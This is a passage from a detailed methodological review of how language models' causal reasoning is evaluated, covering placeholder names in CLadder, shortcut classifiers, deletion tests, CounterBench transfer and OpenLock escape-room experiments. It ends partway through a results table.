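The first is the mix of questions, because an average over the whole benchmark can hide a larger effect on one kind of question. The small models' gap in Caliper is only about 3.3 points when averaged over all three levels. Yu later tested four models on 1,000 CLadder questions that were not limited to interventions and found gaps between 1.0 and 2.8 points, most of them too small to distinguish from zero.

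Floor effects may also have hidden a drop in 2023. CLadder reported 62% for GPT-4 and 44% for LLaMA-1, so some of the models it tested had little or no accuracy to lose. The wording also differed, because CLadder's generator puts invented words into its sentence templates, whereas Caliper edits finished sentences and sometimes breaks them.

Caliper's results with invented words still suggest that names matter. Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B scored between 60% and 65% on intervention questions with familiar names, but near chance on questions CLadder had generated with invented words. Neither set had undergone Caliper's word-swapping, so the swapping can't explain this difference. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain different questions, but it is better evidence of a name effect than the absence of a gap within the invented-word set.

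For a stronger model, the effect seems to disappear. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on the invented-word questions and between 94.2% and 95.2% on CLadder's other three sets. Its accuracy could have fallen by more than 40 points before reaching chance, so a floor effect can't explain this result. Clarke and colleagues argue that recent models have learned patterns in CLadder's templates. Such patterns can remain when the names change, so these scores don't establish that GPT-5.5 reasons from the causal structure.

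### Which replacement is best?

No replacement is neutral. The table shows what each common type does to the claim that smoking causes cancer.

| Replacement | Result | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered symbols | X1 causes X2 | The numbers suggest an order |
| Random strings | Xj92Lp causes Qv31Td | The strings are hard to keep apart |
| Invented words | Ziblo causes truq | The words may not fit the grammar |
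| Unfamiliar real words | Kenaf causes abaca | The words have their own associations |
| One general label | [CONDITION] causes [CONDITION] | Both variables have the same name |

The choice of symbol can change the result. Yu gave Qwen2.5-14B the same 200 CLadder questions with several sets of symbols. The gap was 1.0 point with "foo" and "bar", 3.5 with X1 and X2, and 8.5 with VAR_A and VAR_B. These sets all remove the familiar names equally well, so the gap should have stayed the same if it measured only the loss of those names. The sample is small, but the 7.5-point range is as large as Caliper's average gap on intervention questions.

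Deußer and colleagues compared other ways of replacing names using GPT-4o mini. On a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, the model scored 73% with the original names and 70% with numbered labels. Random strings did about as well as numbered labels or slightly worse. Replacing every name of one type with the same general label lowered the score to 58%, and replacing all names with the same blank marker lowered it to 52%. Giving different things different names mattered more than what the new names looked like. Telling the model that the text had been anonymized made no clear difference.

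Real words read more naturally but can mislead. *SetLexSem Challenge* (2024), which tests language models on simple operations on sets of words, reports that accuracy at finding the words common to two sets fell from 98.6% to 68.7% when the sets contained related words, such as "ganja" in one and "marijuana" in the other. The operation doesn't depend on meaning. In a causal story, two related replacements could similarly suggest a link that the graph doesn't contain.

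Real words work better than placeholders for commonsense questions because they can keep the question answerable. *VarBench* (2024) substituted new values rather than symbols into a commonsense benchmark, and the average accuracy of 15 open models fell only from 73.3% to 69.1%. The models and questions differ from Caliper's, so the smaller drop doesn't prove that deleted premises caused the large gap on CRASS. Replacing "vase" with "cushion" and changing the correct answer to match would test whether a model uses the noun properly, which replacing it with "X1" cannot do.

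Familiar names can also lower accuracy when a story contradicts a model's general knowledge. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on stories such as one in which a stressful job causes a lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier. When asked whether one event caused another, GPT-4o often ignored the story and answered from general knowledge. It did much better when it only had to write out the causal graph and a program read the answer from the graph. With placeholders, it would have no general knowledge of the events to use, so the name gap for these stories could be negative.

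Yu and Zhou used only commonsense stories for their main CLadder results. Adding stories whose right answers contradict common beliefs would help distinguish between two explanations of the gap. If models answer from belief, placeholders should lower accuracy on the commonsense stories and raise it on the added ones. If placeholders only make the text harder to follow, accuracy should fall on both.

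An evaluator could also remove the names gradually. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on numerical prediction tasks with none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the variable names shown. Real names improved predictions, and using background knowledge this way is legitimate when the model has to estimate the relationships itself. When a causal question already includes the arrows and numbers, restoring the names one at a time would show whether the performance gap between real names and placeholders comes from replacing the names of the cause and effect in the question or from having any unfamiliar symbol in the text.

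## Can a model score well without using the causal structure?

GPT-5.5 scores well on CLadder even when the questions use invented words, but its scores don't establish whether it reasons from the causal structure or from patterns in the templates. In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues showed convincingly that CLadder's generator puts superficial patterns into its questions. They conclude that recent models most likely score well because they learned these patterns from CLadder data during training. Their evidence that the leading models rely on the patterns is weaker, and some of their results count against that conclusion.

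### Comparing two numbers

The average treatment effect is the difference between what would happen if everyone received a treatment and what would happen if nobody did. Suppose a question states that 40% of untreated patients recover and 65% of treated patients do, then asks whether treatment will increase the chance of recovery. A model can answer in two steps:

1. Check whether the second number is larger than the first.
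2. Check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease".

Here the second number is larger and the word is "increase", so the answer is yes. The rule doesn't use the graph or the names. Clarke and colleagues plotted the first two probabilities in CLadder's treatment-effect questions and found that this rule separates the yes answers from the no answers almost perfectly, even though some questions list up to seven probabilities. They found a very similar pattern in questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, which is the effect among people who received the treatment.

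Comparing the two numbers is the correct method, though, when nothing influences both treatment and recovery. It fails when something influences both, as in the clinic described earlier, where physicians gave one treatment only to the oldest patients.

Even then, the comparison can give the right answer by luck. In the kidney-stone example, treatment helped with stones of either size, so a reader who looked only at small stones would correctly conclude that it helps on average. If treatment instead raised recovery by 10 percentage points for small stones but lowered it by 20 for large ones, and 60% of patients had small stones, the average effect would be 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.20 = −0.02. The same reader would still conclude that treatment helps on average, when it actually lowers recovery by 2 points.

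CLadder evidently has few treatment-effect questions on which adjusting properly and comparing two numbers give different answers, so models using either method get nearly the same score. An evaluator could tell the models apart by testing them on such questions, where a model that only compares would score close to zero.

A model can find this shortcut without having seen CLadder. Clarke and colleagues tested four open models that probably had little or no exposure to the benchmark. The models scored between 52% and 64% overall, but between 80% and 97% on treatment-effect questions.

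### Answers fixed in advance

The generator's code contains more shortcuts. Collider-bias questions describe two independent causes of one effect, report a correlation between the causes among cases where the effect is present, and ask whether one cause affects the other. Whatever the size of the correlation, the answer is always no, or always yes if the question asks whether one cause does *not* affect the other. These answers are correct because looking only at cases with the effect can create a correlation between independent causes. But no contrasting question has the opposite answer, so a model can learn the answer from the phrasing.

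A model can also get the answer from the story alone. In CLadder's "easy" set, the causes in each story have effects in consistent directions, so knowing the story is often enough. The "hard" set reverses those directions, so a model that relied only on the story would do well on the easy set and badly on the hard one. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy set and 94.5% on the hard set, so its score doesn't come from giving a fixed answer for each story.

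### What a simple classifier can score

To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on an answer, without giving it the causal graph. Its inputs were features such as the question's length, the first, second and last probabilities, whether the first was larger than the second, and whether phrases like "more likely" or "instead of" appeared. They generated 9,866 new questions, trained the forest on nine tenths of them, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing.

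The forest scored 87%. The table compares it with two OpenAI models on some of the ten question types, in percent.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, no reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Effect on the treated | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
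| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

A score of 87% on CLadder is therefore not evidence of causal reasoning by itself. But the individual rows suggest that the models hadn't learned the same shortcuts as the forest. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% of the collider bias questions right, even though they have the simplest shortcut. On effects among the treated, both reasoning models scored about ten points lower than the forest. On deterministic counterfactuals, where fixed rules determine the outcome, both models were right more than 93% of the time, while the forest did no better than guessing.

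The models could have learned other patterns that the forest's features don't capture. An evaluator could check this by comparing each model's accuracy on the questions the forest gets right with its accuracy on those the forest gets wrong, within a single question type. Similar accuracy on both would be evidence that the model doesn't rely on the forest's shortcuts.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, made this comparison across 19 benchmarks, using simpler classifiers that mostly counted words and pairs of adjacent words. Nine were predictable by their standard, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no test. On those nine, models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on questions whose answers the classifiers could predict. The evidence for this was moderate, and those questions may simply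 have been easier.

According to Clarke and colleagues, that study found CLadder to be among the benchmarks least susceptible to shortcuts of this kind. The two results are compatible because the earlier classifiers were very unlikely to find the treatment-effect rule. They added up a weight for each word, but "increase" goes with yes when the second number is larger and with no when it is smaller, so the word alone predicts nothing if both cases are equally common. They also treated "40%" as just another word, without a size or a position. The forest received the comparison between the two numbers as an input and could combine it with the wording. Pacchiardi and colleagues had warned that they checked only a narrow set of cues.

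### Why new questions don't prevent learning the patterns

Generating new questions for each test stops a model from reciting memorized answers, such as recalling that a particular question with 40% and 65% in it had the answer yes. But the model can still learn to compare the two numbers, which works on every later question from the same template.

Clarke and colleagues tested this by training their four open models on public CLadder questions and then scoring them on the newly generated ones. All four scored above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. CLadder's full public release contains 41,748 questions, so a model trained on it could have had far more examples than it needed to reach these scores.

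The researchers argue that models of such different sizes would not improve at the same rate if they were learning to reason. This argument is suggestive, but training could also have taught the models the right formulas, or how to do the arithmetic without writing it down. Questions on which the shortcut and the formula give different answers would again show which one the models use.

Some of the new questions may have repeated old ones. In the configuration that the researchers used, the generator can produce only 74 distinct questions about which variables to adjust for, 432 about collider bias and 960 deterministic counterfactuals, so running it again for these types mostly produces the same questions. The three types together make up 15% of the test.

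It is less clear which commercial models have learned from CLadder. Its data has appeared in more than 20 other evaluations and in many public copies, so exposure is likely. Clarke and colleagues also cite a remark by Maasch and colleagues, who built CausalARC, that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked to. Scores have risen steadily with release date, from slightly above chance to over 90%, but models released later are also better at arithmetic and most other things. Exposure may give a model a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the model needs one to score well.

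### Deleting the graph

If a model reasons from the causal structure, removing that structure should lower its accuracy. Each CLadder question opens with a statement of background conditions and a description of the causal graph. Clarke and colleagues deleted each part separately, then both, and tested five frontier models on the edited questions. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

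They take this as evidence that the models weren't using the graph, but a capable reader might also answer correctly without it. The test used commonsense stories, and a model that reads about gender, competitive departments and admissions can fill in the missing arrows from memory. Deleting the graph from the invented-word version would check this. Nobody has background knowledge about how "ziblo" affects "truq", so if accuracy still barely fell, the models would have to be using something other than the story to get the answer.

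A model could be relying on the list of probabilities, which Jin's generator chooses to suit the correct formula. If a question gives separate recovery rates for small and large stones, along with the share of patients who have each, a reader can guess that the answer requires adjusting for stone size. Part of the structure can therefore be guessed from the numbers even after the sentences about the graph are deleted.

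A better deletion test would use numbers that fit two causal graphs that give opposite answers. Suppose a drug, blood pressure and recovery are related as follows.

| Blood pressure | Share of drug takers | Share of others | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| High | 80% | 20% | 50% | 40% |

In one pair of questions, 58% of patients who take a drug recover, compared with 72% of those who don't, but at either level of blood pressure the recovery rate is 10 points higher among those who take it. Whether the drug helps depends on the direction of the arrow between the drug and blood pressure. If blood pressure came first and doctors gave the drug mostly to patients with high pressure, the overall comparison is unfair and the drug helps. If patients took the drug at random and it raised their blood pressure, the 14-point drop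 is the drug's real effect and the drug does harm. Once the evaluator deletes the description of the graph, the two questions have the same text but different right answers, so no model can average more than 50% on the pair.

### Deleting the numbers

Clarke and colleagues also deleted the first probability, the second, or all of them. They expected accuracy to fall to 50%, because the answer could no longer be calculated, but the models scored between 11 and 21 points above chance.

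When only one number is missing, a model can score above 50% by guessing from the numbers that remain. Suppose a question states that 80% of treated patients recover but omits the rate for untreated patients. The missing rate is more likely to be below 80% than above it, so the best guess is that treatment helps. If both rates were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, guessing this way would be right 75% of the time. CLadder's numbers don't follow that distribution exactly, but similar guessing could give a model with no knowledge of the template a score of 61% to 71%.

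This can't explain success when all the numbers are removed, but some questions can be answered without them. The answer to a collider-bias question doesn't depend on the correlation, and questions about adjustment and deterministic counterfactuals don't require probabilities. If the average includes all ten question types, a model that answered 90% of the questions that don't need numbers correctly and guessed on the rest would score 56%. A familiar story could raise the score further, since a model that knows smoking is harmful can guess the direction of the effect without the cancer rates.

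The deletions show that much of a CLadder score comes from something other than calculation from the stated facts. Before attributing that part to learned patterns, an evaluator would have to work out the best score someone could reach by guessing from what remains in each shortened question. Using invented words would remove the hints in the story, and leaving out the question types that need no numbers would remove the remaining help.

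### Deleting one word

In another experiment, the researchers removed one token at a time from questions about the overall probability of an outcome and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. Accuracy on one question fell from 100% to about 0% when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different names, accuracy rose from 8% to almost 100% after any of several deletions.

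Someone working through the calculation would not change their answer because the word "hard" was missing, but unstable arithmetic could produce the same behavior as reliance on a superficial pattern. The model has to multiply and add several percentages to answer such a question. If it can't write anything down, it may end up almost evenly split between yes and no, and a small change could then reverse most of its answers.

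GPT-5.2's accuracy on this type of question rises from 75% without reasoning to 99% with it, which fits the second explanation. Repeating the deletions with reasoning switched on would test this directly. If removing "hard" still reversed the answer, difficulty with mental arithmetic would no longer be a plausible explanation. Measuring how strongly the model favored yes or no before each deletion would also show whether the answers that reversed were nearly tied beforehand.

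### Moving to CounterBench

If models have learned to reason about causes, their ability should carry over to a test that someone else wrote. CounterBench is a benchmark of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names and a design similar to CLadder's. Clarke and colleagues ran seven OpenAI models on 1,200 CounterBench questions, testing two of the models both with and without reasoning. The scores ranged from 48.6% to 52.2%, and guessing would give 50%. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%.

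Clarke and colleagues conclude that high performance on CLadder doesn't generalize. This would be their most damaging result if it held up, but it conflicts with an earlier one. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models on CounterBench as a comparison for their own benchmark. The models scored between 76.7% (Qwen3-Max) and 85.7% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%, whereas Clarke and colleagues report that it scored 51.9% without reasoning and 50.3% with reasoning.

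A difference of more than 30 points for the same model suggests a fault in one of the tests. The chance-level scores are suspicious. Clarke and colleagues also tested their four open models before training them, and all 13 results fell within 2.2 points of 50%. With 1,200 questions, guessing would typically give a score within about three points of 50%. It would be strange for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and a reasoning version of GPT-5.6 Sol to score no better than guessing on a task that can mostly be solved using a few dozen word and number features.

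Bad labels in CounterBench are probably not the cause, because the forest and Wang and colleagues' models could not have reached 80% if the labels were random. The problem more likely lies in how the answers were requested or scored. The prompt asked for one word, and the scoring program may have misread the replies or matched them to the wrong questions. Counting how often each model said yes when the right answer was yes, and how often when it was no, would show whether a model always gave the same reply. Reading 50 replies beside their questions would show whether they were mismatched.

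The result, even if correct, fits poorly with the researchers' argument. After training on 4,000 CLadder questions, their open models scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns from the same data, they should have benefited too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the frontier models don't seem to rely on the features that carried over for the forest and the trained models.

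It is also unclear why the forest did so well on CounterBench. It was at chance on CLadder's own deterministic counterfactuals, yet it predicted four fifths of the answers on CounterBench, which is made up of counterfactuals. Removing its features one at a time would show which ones CounterBench shares with CLadder.

The higher scores don't establish causal reasoning either. Four of the six models that Wang and colleagues tested beat the forest's 79.1% by one to seven points, and the other two scored lower.

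### Three controls for a new test

Each of these experiments suggests a control for a test built from matched stories, such as the economy and weather ones. A simple classifier should come first, because it takes little compute and can reveal problems before anyone tests a language model. It should be trained on whatever examples are public, and its features should include both words and comparisons between numbers, given what the word-counting classifiers missed in CLadder.

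The evaluator should also keep each cover story entirely in the training part or entirely in the test part. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) shows why, using a benchmark of questions about visual scenes. A random forest that never saw the scenes scored 43.0 when questions about the same scene could appear in both parts, and 38.8 when they couldn't. A low score from one classifier gives limited reassurance, since a stronger one might find patterns it missed.

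For a deletion test, the evaluator needs to know the best possible score after the deletion. In the economy story, the evaluator could remove the sentence that says which variables are causes, and pair each question with one that has a different answer but whose text becomes identical once the sentence is gone. The best possible score on the pairs is then 50%, so a model that scores higher must be using something the evaluator failed to delete.

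The last control is a second test, written by different authors with different templates. Before giving it to language models, the evaluator should run the first test's classifier on it. CounterBench would have failed this check, because a forest that had learned only CLadder's patterns could answer most of it. The second test should also include a few very easy questions in the same format. If a frontier model gets those wrong, the fault is probably in the prompt or the scoring.

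Clarke and colleagues also suggest keeping a generator and all its output private, as some evaluations of causal inference methods have done. This works best for models the evaluator can run locally. A commercial model's provider receives every question the evaluator sends, so the questions are no longer fully private after the first test.

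## Do models carry a causal structure into a new environment?

CLadder describes the causal graph in the question, but in OpenLock, a virtual escape room, a player has to discover the graph by pushing levers. The player then enters another room with the same graph but the levers in different places. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (April 2026) tests four language models on this game and concludes that they can't use a structure they already know until they have learned the new room's layout. But even a perfect player who knew the graph would show much the same delay, so the results don't establish that the models have this limitation.

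### How the rooms work

*Human Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game. A room has seven levers and a locked door. In the full version, four levers are active and the other three never move. In each attempt, the player moves two levers and then tries the door, after which the room resets. Three pairs of levers open the door, and the player has 30 attempts to find all of them.

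| Graph | Pairs that open the door | What moves at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | A then B, A then C, A then D | Only A |
| Common effect | B then A, C then A, D then A | B, C and D |

In a common-cause room, pushing A frees the other three active levers, and pushing any of those unlocks the door. In a common-effect room, pushing B, C or D frees A, and pushing A unlocks the door. A lever that the player pushes too early stays still, just like an inactive one.

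The positions of the active levers change between rooms, so remembering that the upper-left lever came first doesn't help in the next room. But in the original game, active levers are always grey and inactive ones white. Nobody tells the players about this colour rule, which is unrelated to the graph, but they can learn it in one room and use it in the next.

### What people and earlier programs did

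In the 2018 experiment, Edmonds and colleagues divided 240 students into six groups. Two groups played five full rooms, all with the same graph. The other four groups played six easier rooms, with three active levers and two solutions each, and then one full room. The full room had the same kind of graph as the easier rooms for two of these groups and the opposite kind for the other two.

Students did better in the last room when its causal graph matched the one in their earlier rooms, for both common cause (p = 0.01) and common effect (p < 0.001). All four groups had played six rooms, so practice with the controls and colours can't explain the difference. The students evidently carried over something about the structure, though the experiment can't separate the benefit of a matching graph from the harm of a non-matching one.

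The same researchers tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Their program had 300 attempts per room and went through the full rooms ten times, yet it found fewer solutions as training went on. *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger test of six reinforcement-learning methods, with 700 attempts per room and 200 passes through the rooms. Several methods learned to open the doors, but only one benefited from training in the earlier rooms, and only with the common-cause graph. The others did worse in the full rooms after that training than without it.

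Edmonds and colleagues also built a learner that assumes from the start that rooms share a causal structure. It keeps a probability for each possible structure and separately learns which colours, positions and actions tend to make something happen. Like the students, it got 30 attempts per room and visited each room once, and it performed similarly to them. A matching source helped it significantly in common-effect rooms but not in common-cause ones.

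In a supplement to the published version, *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2020), the researchers switched off the part of the learner that learns structure. The learner then needed more attempts, but its results followed similar trends from room to room. Whether the earlier rooms had a matching graph no longer made a significant difference. Improvement across rooms is therefore weak evidence that a player has learned the graph. It is much better to test whether the player does worse after earlier rooms whose graph doesn't match.

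### Four language models in the rooms

*Grounding Before Generalizing* tested DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All four played in text, with a prompt that listed each lever's position, colour and state, all previous actions, and the number of solutions left. After every action, the model learned whether anything had changed.

In the baseline condition, each model played single rooms without seeing solutions from another room, about 30 times per graph. In the transfer condition, the prompt also gave all three solutions to another room with the same graph, written as instructions to push one named lever, then another, then try the door. The table gives the average number of attempts to find all three solutions, and its human figures come from the 2018 experiment. Failed runs evidently count as 30 attempts.

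| Player | Baseline | Transfer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +11% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | −18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10% |

Among the models, only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. Claude saved more attempts than Gemini did (2.8 versus 1.8), but its results varied much more from run to run. At baseline, all the models except DeepSeek needed significantly fewer attempts than people, so the researchers' claim is about what the models gained from the source, not how well they played.

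The researchers then counted the attempts for each solution separately. People needed 9.0 attempts to find the first solution at baseline and 5.0 after playing earlier rooms. None of the models improved significantly on the first solution. On the second, Gemini went from 3.30 attempts to 1.13 and DeepSeek from 7.52 to 5.57, while GPT-5.2 and Claude again did not improve significantly.

The researchers describe the missing early gain as a need for "environmental grounding". They think people use an abstract schema from the first attempt, whereas a model doesn't use its structural knowledge until it has found a solution in the new room. They call this difference qualitative, but allow that the delay could partly reflect how models learn from examples in a prompt.

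### What knowing the graph is worth

To interpret the delay, we need to know how much a perfect player would gain from knowing the graph at each stage. We start with a player who learns only whether the door opened. There are 7 × 6 = 42 ordered pairs of levers, three of which work. Before the first attempt, every pair is equally likely to work under either graph, because any lever could be A.

If K of N options work and a player tries them in random order, the first success takes (N + 1) / (K + 1) tries on average. Here that is 43 / 4 = 10.75 attempts. The player can lower the average to about 9.3 by trying every lever in each position before repeating any. This order works equally well for both graphs, so knowing which graph the room has doesn't reduce the average number of attempts.

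Knowing the graph saves attempts once the player has found a solution. Suppose it was the upper lever, then the left one. In a common-cause room, the other two solutions also start with the upper lever, so two of the five candidates for the second push work. A player who knows the graph therefore needs 6 / 3 = 2 attempts on average to find the next solution. A player who doesn't must also consider the five pairs that end with the left lever. Two of the resulting ten candidates work, so trying them in random order takes 11 / 3, or about 3.7 attempts on average. Alternating between the two groups takes 3.5.

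In the real game, the player also sees which levers move. A good player can then push untried levers until one moves, start every later attempt with that lever, and follow it with a different lever each time, beginning with those that didn't move earlier. In a common-cause room, the player can test two levers per attempt until finding A, after which three of the six possible partners work. This method takes about 3.5 attempts to find the first solution in a common-cause room and about 3.9 in a common-effect room. The player doesn't need to know the graph to use it, and knowing the graph wouldn't help in the common-cause room and would save less than a tenth of an attempt in the common-effect room.

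A player who also knows that only grey levers matter has four to consider instead of seven. The table gives the averages for the best search when half the rooms have each graph. The figures for the second solution assume that the first attempt succeeded, so no earlier failures have narrowed the search.

| What the player can use | First solution, graph unknown | First solution, graph known | Second solution, graph unknown | Second solution, graph known |
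|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the door opened | 9.3 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Also which levers moved | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Also the colour rule | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

A player who knows the full colour rule and the graph needs four attempts on average, two for the first solution and one for each of the others. Edmonds and colleagues got the same figure by allowing one attempt to work out what the levers do and three to open the door.

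In every row, knowing the graph gives the player almost no advantage until they have found one solution. A model that had transferred the graph perfectly and searched well would therefore show no gain on the first solution and a gain on the second. The researchers found this pattern in Gemini and DeepSeek and interpreted it as a limitation. But every player has to do the grounding, meaning find out which lever plays which part, because three solutions from an old room don't show which lever is A in the new one.

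Knowing the graph could still help an imperfect player find the first solution. A player who expects a single starting lever may stick with it once it moves, while a beginner might try others. Both people and models used more attempts at baseline than the best search requires, so they had room to improve. An early benefit from the graph is therefore possible, but given the calculation, its absence is poor evidence against transfer.

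### Why did Gemini need only 1.13 attempts?

Gemini finds the second solution in fewer than the 2.0 attempts needed by a player who knows the graph but gets feedback only from the door. It also needs fewer attempts than a player who sees the levers move but can't tell active levers from inactive ones. In a common-cause room, that player has to keep trying partners for A. Three of the six partners work, so a player who skips those that have already failed still needs an average of 7 / 4 = 1.75 attempts to get from one solution to the next. Even if common-effect rooms took only the minimum of one attempt, the average over both graphs would be about 1.4.

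So Gemini must have had some way to pick out the active levers, probably by their colour. The study reports that the prompts listed colours, but not whether grey still marked the active levers. If grey did, a player who knows the graph would find the second solution in exactly one attempt, and Gemini came very close to that.

The baseline runs support this explanation. Gemini found all three solutions in every run, taking 9.08 attempts on average, with 4.75 for the first solution, 3.30 for the second and 1.03 for the third. By the third, it had apparently worked out both the graph and the remaining active lever without any source. Reading the old solutions let it play that well on the second solution.

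The transfer runs took 7.33 attempts in total. If each run again found every solution and the third solution again took about one attempt, the first took about 5.2, slightly more than at baseline. Gemini's whole gain thus came after its first success, when the graph becomes useful. Its gain of 2.17 attempts on the second solution is larger than the perfect player's because Gemini's baseline search for that solution was inefficient, leaving more room for improvement.

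The other models' results are better reasons to doubt transfer. DeepSeek still needed 5.57 attempts for the second solution, more than twice what the graph allows even when only the door gives feedback. It may have used the old solutions only some of the time. GPT-5.2 took slightly more attempts overall with the source than without it, and showed no significant gain on the second solution, where a gain should have appeared. Claude had less room to improve than DeepSeek, since it found the second solution in 2.62 attempts in the baseline runs the researchers analysed.

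### Do the two graphs differ in difficulty?

GPT-5.2 found every solution in all its common-cause rooms, averaging 11.8 attempts. In common-effect rooms it succeeded 67% of the time and averaged 19.7 attempts. Gemini also did better with a common cause (8.1 attempts against 10.0). Claude needed fewer attempts with a common effect (14.6 against 16.9), but that difference could easily be chance.

The researchers take these differences as a sign that the models rely on biases from their training data instead of an abstract idea of causal structure. They report no significant asymmetry in people, who averaged 19.4 attempts with a common cause and 22.0 with a common effect.

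The original experiment showed more asymmetry than this comparison suggests. Among students who played five full rooms, those with common-effect rooms needed significantly more attempts by the fifth room. Common effect was harder again in the transfer rooms, this time by a clear margin (p < 0.001). It was also harder for the reinforcement-learning programs and the structure-learning program.

Edmonds and colleagues suggest that common-effect rooms are harder because of the feedback they give. In a common-cause room, a wrong first push moves nothing, and once A has moved, any other active lever opens the door. In a common-effect room, the player may push B and then C, see both move, and still find the door locked. When the colours are unknown, the perfect player also needs slightly more attempts to find the first solution in a common-effect room, averaging 3.9 compared with 3.5 in a common-cause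 room. A model that needs a few more attempts in common-effect rooms may therefore be responding to a real difference in difficulty. GPT-5.2's gap of eight attempts is much larger than the gap in people's baseline results, and difficulty alone may not explain it.

### People and models prepared differently

The people in the transfer condition had played six rooms, while the models had read three lines of solutions. The human baseline appears to come from players in their first room, who were still learning the game, so comparing them with players in their seventh room measures everything people learn from six rooms, including how to play.

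Some of those lessons help with the first solution regardless of the graph. Players learn that white levers never move. They also learn that they never need to pull a lever, which matters because the original game let them push or pull. The colour rule alone reduces the number of attempts a perfect player needs to find the first solution from 3.7 to 2.0. At least in the example the researchers print, the solutions given to the models identified levers by position, so they wouldn't have taught the colour rule.

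Edmonds, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Decomposing Human Causal Learning*, studied how 160 students improved over the six easier rooms, after excluding those who failed to finish any of the rooms. In both groups, the effort needed to find the first solution fell significantly after the first room and again after a later one. The effort needed to find the second solution fell significantly only after the first room. The researchers attribute the overall improvement to learning which levers matter and learning how solutions fit together. We would expect these longer-lasting gains on the first solution if players were still learning which levers to try.

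The four attempts people saved on the first solution therefore don't show that an abstract schema guided them from the start. The evidence that they transferred structure comes from comparing the matching and non-matching groups, but that comparison used the total for all three solutions. Counting each solution separately in the same data would show whether the matching graph helped people before their first success. If it helped only afterwards, people and models would both show delayed transfer.

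The description of the model experiment also includes no condition with a non-matching source. Gemini may have learned from the old solutions that every solution starts with the same lever, which is the common-cause graph. It may instead have learned only that solutions share a lever, which is true of both graphs, or that it should vary a successful attempt instead of starting over. Any of these would make the second solution easier to find.

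Giving Gemini solutions from the opposite graph would help separate these explanations. Suppose it has identified the active levers and has just found that the upper lever followed by the left one opens the door. If it relies on the source solutions, its next attempt should succeed when the source matches, but when the source doesn't match, it will keep the wrong lever and should need two attempts. If it uses only the fact that solutions share a lever, it should average about 1.5 attempts with either source.

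Evaluators could also make the preparation fairer by having models play six rooms themselves, as people did, with colours that change meaning from room to room so that only the graph carries over. They could make the first solution a test of transfer as well by telling the player which lever all three solutions share and reporting only whether the door opened. A player who knows the graph would then know from the first attempt whether to push that lever first or second, and would have six pairs to try, three of which work. That player would need 1.75 attempts on average to find the first solution, compared with 3.0 for a player who had to try both orders.

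## Do fine-tuning and internal activity reveal structure apart from wording?

In the escape-room experiment, everything a model could transfer was in its prompt. An evaluator can instead fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on chosen examples. If a model trained on economy stories then does better on weather stories, the training must have taught it something that helps with both. To find out whether the causal structure is what helped, the evaluator can control what the two sets of stories share or examine the model's internal activity.

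### Training on graphs and testing in ordinary language

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) presents the same planning problems in words, as graphs and as Python code. In one problem, preparing a salad takes 30 minutes, making the dressing takes 10, and dressing and serving the salad takes 5. With unlimited helpers, the first two steps can happen together, so the shortest possible time is 35 minutes. In the graph version, the model is given a list of which numbered step leads to which and has to find the longest path. In the code version, it is given a function that finds longest paths and has to work out what the function returns. The arrows in the graphs mean "must come before", so the graphs aren't causal models, but the same design would work for causal stories.

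The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one form at a time (graphs, code or ordinary language), then tested them on all three. Training on graphs or code alone didn't reliably improve the models' answers in ordinary language. Even where it helped significantly, scores stayed well below those on the trained form. Results were similar for math problems. After training on Python versions, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 58.5% of new Python problems but only 24.0% of the ordinary-language ones. Training in ordinary language raised its ordinary-language score to 40.5%.

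In one printed example about a fishing trip, buying a pole and buying bait can happen at the same time, so the correct total is 80 minutes. The graph-trained model added up every step and answered 85. It had learned to find longest paths in lists of arrows, but didn't treat the fishing problem as a longest-path problem.

Training on graphs first and ordinary language second worked much better. The table gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in percent on 225 new problems after reinforcement learning.

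| Training | Ordinary language | African American English |
|---|---|---|
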